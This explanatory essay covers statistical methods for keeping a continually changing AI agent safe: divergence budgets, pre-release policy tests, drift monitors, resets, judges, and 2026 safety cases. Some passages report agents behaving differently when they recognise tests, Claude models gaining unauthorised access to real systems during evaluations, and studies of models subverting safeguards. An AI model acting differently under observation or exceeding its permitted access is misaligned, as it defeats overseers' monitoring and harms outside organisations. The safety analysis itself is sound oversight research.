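A guarantee over an agent's whole life has to cover every version of it, including versions developers haven't built yet. A version consists of the weights, memory, tools and instructions together, so saving a lesson to memory creates a new version just as a round of training does. Developers could limit how far any version moves from the first one, test each version before it replaces the last, monitor the agent while it works, or repeatedly reset it to a state they have already tested.

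### A lifetime divergence budget

To set a lifetime budget, developers choose a permanent anchor, such as a trusted first model or a pessimistic imitator, and a limit of K nats. Before using a new version, they measure its KL divergence from the anchor directly, rather than adding up the divergences from each round, and reject the version if the result is above K. If the proxy's error has a sub-Gaussian scale of at most s under the anchor, the new version's average error can't exceed the anchor's by more than s · √(2K), however many rounds came before.

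But the budget restricts good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose the anchor causes a disaster in one task in a million. To guarantee that no later version causes one in more than 1% of tasks, the budget can be at most about 0.08 nats per task. If the anchor succeeds at half its tasks, no version within that budget can succeed at more than 70% of them. Succeeding every time would take only 0.69 nats, so a budget of 5 nats would allow it, but that budget would also let the disaster rate reach 41%.

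A budget for the agent's whole life is stricter still, because divergence adds up over tasks. If a million tasks share a budget of 10 nats, each gets 0.00001 nats on average, and the average success rate can rise by at most 0.22 percentage points. Renewing the budget for every task allows useful improvement, but the risk also recurs with every task, so a disaster rate of 1% would mean 10,000 disasters in a million tasks.

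The budget doesn't protect against flaws the anchor already has, such as bad behavior in long sessions. It also can't help when people's preferences change, since the anchor doesn't change with them.

### Testing each version before it replaces the last

Developers can allow larger changes if they test each new version first. Researchers call this safe policy improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines an algorithm as safe if it has at most a chosen probability, δ, of proposing a policy that performs below a chosen floor. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) gives a typical procedure:

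1. Split the available data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to estimate how much the candidate improves on the current policy, and subtract a margin for chance.
4. Adopt the candidate if the result is above zero. Otherwise keep the current policy.

With n test tasks and standard deviation σ, the margin is z · σ/√n, where z is 1.64 for a 5% error rate. If σ is 0.5, an estimated improvement of 0.02 needs about 1,700 tasks to pass.

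The split prevents a form of overoptimization. Suppose developers compare 100 candidates that are exactly as good as the current policy, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The highest-scoring candidate will look about 0.05 better than it is on the data used to select it. Its score on new data doesn't have this bias.

Thomas and colleagues proposed two versions of the test in 2015. One uses confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size. The other uses a t-test, which needs less data but assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* calls the t-test version only "semi-safe". The difference matters when disasters are rare, because a sample without any makes the rewards look much less variable than they are.

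Developers can sometimes test a new policy without running it. The algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does this before each release by reweighting records of the deployed policy. A record counts double if the new policy would have been twice as likely to act as the old one did. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but n reweighted records are only about as informative as n/(1 + χ²) records from the new policy itself, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. If χ² is 49, 10,000 records are about as informative as 200. Over a long task χ² can be extremely large, so testing most agents would require running the new version, in a sandbox or with a few users.

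*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) repeats the test, with each accepted driving policy becoming the next baseline. Its rule compares a cautious estimate of the new policy with an ordinary estimate of the current one, so it can accept a worse policy if the current one's estimate is too low by chance. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) avoids this by using a deliberately high estimate for the deployed policy. Each estimate can fail with probability δ, so the chance of deploying a worse policy at any given time is at most 2δ. The experiments with δ at 5% produced no such deployments, though the theorem allows a chance of up to 10%.

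A moving baseline's performance can still decline if the test tolerates small losses. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a method that copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. With high probability, the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline. If ζ is 0.01 and each policy becomes the next baseline, performance can fall by 0.5 over 50 replacements, even if every test is correct. Developers can prevent this by also testing each version against a fixed floor.

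Testing also rejects some policies that would be improvements. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing tests often lack the statistical power to detect better policies, and so keep the baseline too often. Its method is for policies that apply a simple threshold. It uses a more powerful test and considers several candidates at once, and it found more of the safe improvements, especially when the safety requirement was strict.

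### Keeping the total error rate down

As with round-by-round certificates, the chance of passing a bad version grows with the number of tests. If each of T tests has an error rate of d, the probability of at least one error is at most T · d, even if the errors aren't independent.

For an agent with no planned end date, this limit eventually passes 100%, so the error rates have to shrink. Developers can give test k an error rate of:

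6d/(π²k²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these rates add up to d over infinitely many tests. The table uses d = 5% and scores between 0 and 1. The last column shows how many tasks must be scored to keep the chance of overestimating the average by more than 0.02 within the permitted error rate.

| Test | Permitted error rate | Scored tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4,400 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 10,100 |
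| 100 | 0.00030% | 15,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 21,600 |

The thousandth test is a million times stricter than the first but needs only about five times as many tasks. If developers know in advance that they will run exactly 1,000 tests, they can instead give each test an error rate of 0.005%, which takes about 12,400 tasks each.

The number of tests is the bigger problem. With the shrinking rates, 1,000 tests require about 19 million scored tasks, and each test needs new ones, because developers who keep reusing a test gradually fit their agent to it. Developers could never test every change this way in an agent that saves a lesson after each task, so they would have to hold lessons back and approve them in batches.

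### Monitoring a deployed agent

A test before deployment can't cover later changes, such as new kinds of users or a growing context, so someone has to keep checking. But ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for this. If a developer repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every task, it will eventually signal drift even if there is none.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) solves this problem with bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. The method calculates an upper bound on the average loss before deployment and a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. If the true average loss never rises by more than that tolerance, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit,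 no matter when the developer stops monitoring.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a related method called testing by betting. For example, a monitor could start with $1 and bet that the agent fails in more than 1% of tasks. Each failure multiplies the monitor's money by 5, and each success multiplies it by about 0.96. If the real failure rate is 1% or less, the money doesn't grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If the failure rate is 5%, the monitor reaches $20 in fewer than 100 scored tasks on average.

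These guarantees limit false alarms, but not how long it takes to detect harm. A running average can be especially slow to reveal a change. If an agent fails 1% of the time for 10,000 tasks and then 20% of the time, it has to complete another 556 tasks, with about 111 failures, before the average passes 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, which catches sudden changes sooner but makes an eventual false alarm certain. With a 0.1% error rate per test, the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 steps on average.

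The absence of an alarm also doesn't establish that the agent is safe. To guarantee safety, developers would have to reverse the test and let the agent continue only while an upper bound on its failure rate stays below the limit.

All of this requires true labels, meaning correct judgments of how well the agent did. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by having another model label most of the data. Suppose the model labels 2% of 10,000 tasks as failures. In a separate sample of 200 tasks, it again labels 2% as failures, but people find 5%. The method adds the 3-point difference to its estimate. Its limit on false alarms holds however bad the labeling model is, but the method needs some true labels in every round. Zhang and colleagues note that methods without any labels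 rely on assumptions that are hard to validate.

Their theorem also assumes that the labeled examples within each round are independent, but an agent's consecutive steps usually aren't. Learning during deployment adds another difficulty. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends this kind of monitoring to models that adapt while in use. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies monitors that assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the scores carries no information. Dependence between successive scores can break this assumption, and a model's own adaptation can strengthen that dependence.

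### Returning to a tested state

Developers can avoid having to approve every change to an agent by undoing the changes before each task. They store a version that passed its tests, then restore its weights, memory, tools and instructions each time. If that version fails on a fraction p of tasks, and new tasks still resemble those in the test, it will fail N · p times on average over N tasks, and its failure rate won't grow with the agent's age.

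In the earlier refund example, clearing the customer service agent's memory after every three lessons would keep the refund rate below 0.8%, compared with about 50% after ten lessons without resets.

A reset also erases everything useful the agent has learned, including its knowledge of the customer and its corrections of old mistakes. Frequent resets make long projects impossible unless the agent can leave itself notes, and those notes can carry drift past the reset. Restarts in iterated RLHF have a similar drawback, since in each round the new policy has to relearn what the previous one could do.

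Resetting an agent doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, such as files it changed, messages it sent, and customers who now expect refunds. A guarantee based on resets also doesn't cover drift within a single task unless the tests included tasks of that length. If the original version had a flaw that the tests missed, every reset brings it back.

### Why every method needs a judge

Proxy scores and divergences aren't enough for a guarantee. In the earlier four-round example, the harmless and harmful cases had identical proxy scores and divergences, and could be distinguished only by evidence about the true reward.

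A divergence budget requires this evidence to establish s, and a reset requires it to show that the stored version is good on the tasks it now receives. Tests and monitors require it continually. Old evidence is enough only if someone can show that the agent's current work resembles the work that evidence came from.

A trusted judge can stand in for the true reward, but its errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose the judge's score for any response is wrong by at most b. A measured improvement of g then guarantees a true improvement of only g − 2b, because the judge could overrate the new version by b and underrate the old one by b. More tests don't reduce b. If each version only has to match the previous one, these errors can accumulate, adding up to 2b each round. Holding every version to the same fixed minimum score instead keeps the total error at 2b.

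Developers increasingly use AI judges, which makes b harder to know. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends validating these judges against human experts.

The agent must also behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. This is becoming harder to assume. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If an agent behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a guarantee based on test results won't hold in deployment, even if the labels are perfect and the statistics are correct.

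### Failures too rare to sample

Even with a perfect judge, testing can easily miss very rare failures. If an agent fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, developers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

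After ten thousand trials with no observed failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures, and each new version of the agent needs its own set of trials. If the allowed error rate shrinks with each version as described above, the hundredth version would need about 12.7 million. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the possible failure rate and the required numbers of trials all double.

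Rare failures can be hard to find even after they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no other incident as severe.

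If each incident took up one transcript, the rate was about one in 120 million. A random sample of 3 million transcripts would have had only a 2.5% chance of including any of the incidents. But all four came from evaluations that one partner had built and misconfigured, so the rate in those evaluations was much higher. The average over all transcripts is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the next faulty setup.

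Targeted searches, such as having experts try to provoke a failure, find problems far more efficiently than random sampling. But a search that finds nothing doesn't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how thorough it was.

Several layers of protection can reduce the number of trials needed to support a low disaster rate. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent tries something dangerous and its sandbox fails to stop it. If each happens one time in a thousand and the two are independent, the disaster rate is one in a million. About 3,000 trials of each layer without a failure can support a rate near one in a thousand for that layer, whereas testing the combination directly would take 3 million. But the two failures may not be independent, because an agent capable enough to get around its training may also be the most likely to get around the sandbox.

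### What developers relied on in 2026

AI companies have begun to combine such evidence in safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Like a single-run bound, a safety case therefore depends on certain conditions, and a new context can require a new safety case.

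OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and then to outside users.

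These reviews resemble the tests that decide whether a new policy may replace an old one. However, the reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, rather than calculate a failure probability. OpenAI's argument rests on containment, monitoring and evidence of aligned behavior, not on a divergence bound. It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when alignment is least certain.

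The monitoring looks for dangerous actions rather than a fall in average reward. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models. Unlike the statistical monitors, this system can respond to a single event, but its value depends on how many dangerous actions the classifiers miss.

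In August, OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. Smaller runs are cheaper to stop, but a bound or test result from one doesn't necessarily apply to a larger one.

Outside assessors are examining parts of the argument. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will test whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The first question is the most relevant to reward bounds because it concerns what the proxy reward encouraged.

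Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, none of which is a divergence bound. Two of them are that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Part of the support for the claims comes from experience with earlier models, which is useful evidence but has the same weakness as reusing last round's correlation. The report lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

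Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR, an independent evaluator. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. This reasoning doesn't need a divergence bound either, because an agent that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one however far its goals have drifted. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's report.

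An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve. METR's two reviews of a separate risk, that models could automate research and development, show how quickly this can happen. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models was very low. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because a staff survey was too small, but other evidence indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, for Anthropic's models as of July 15. But METR now thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
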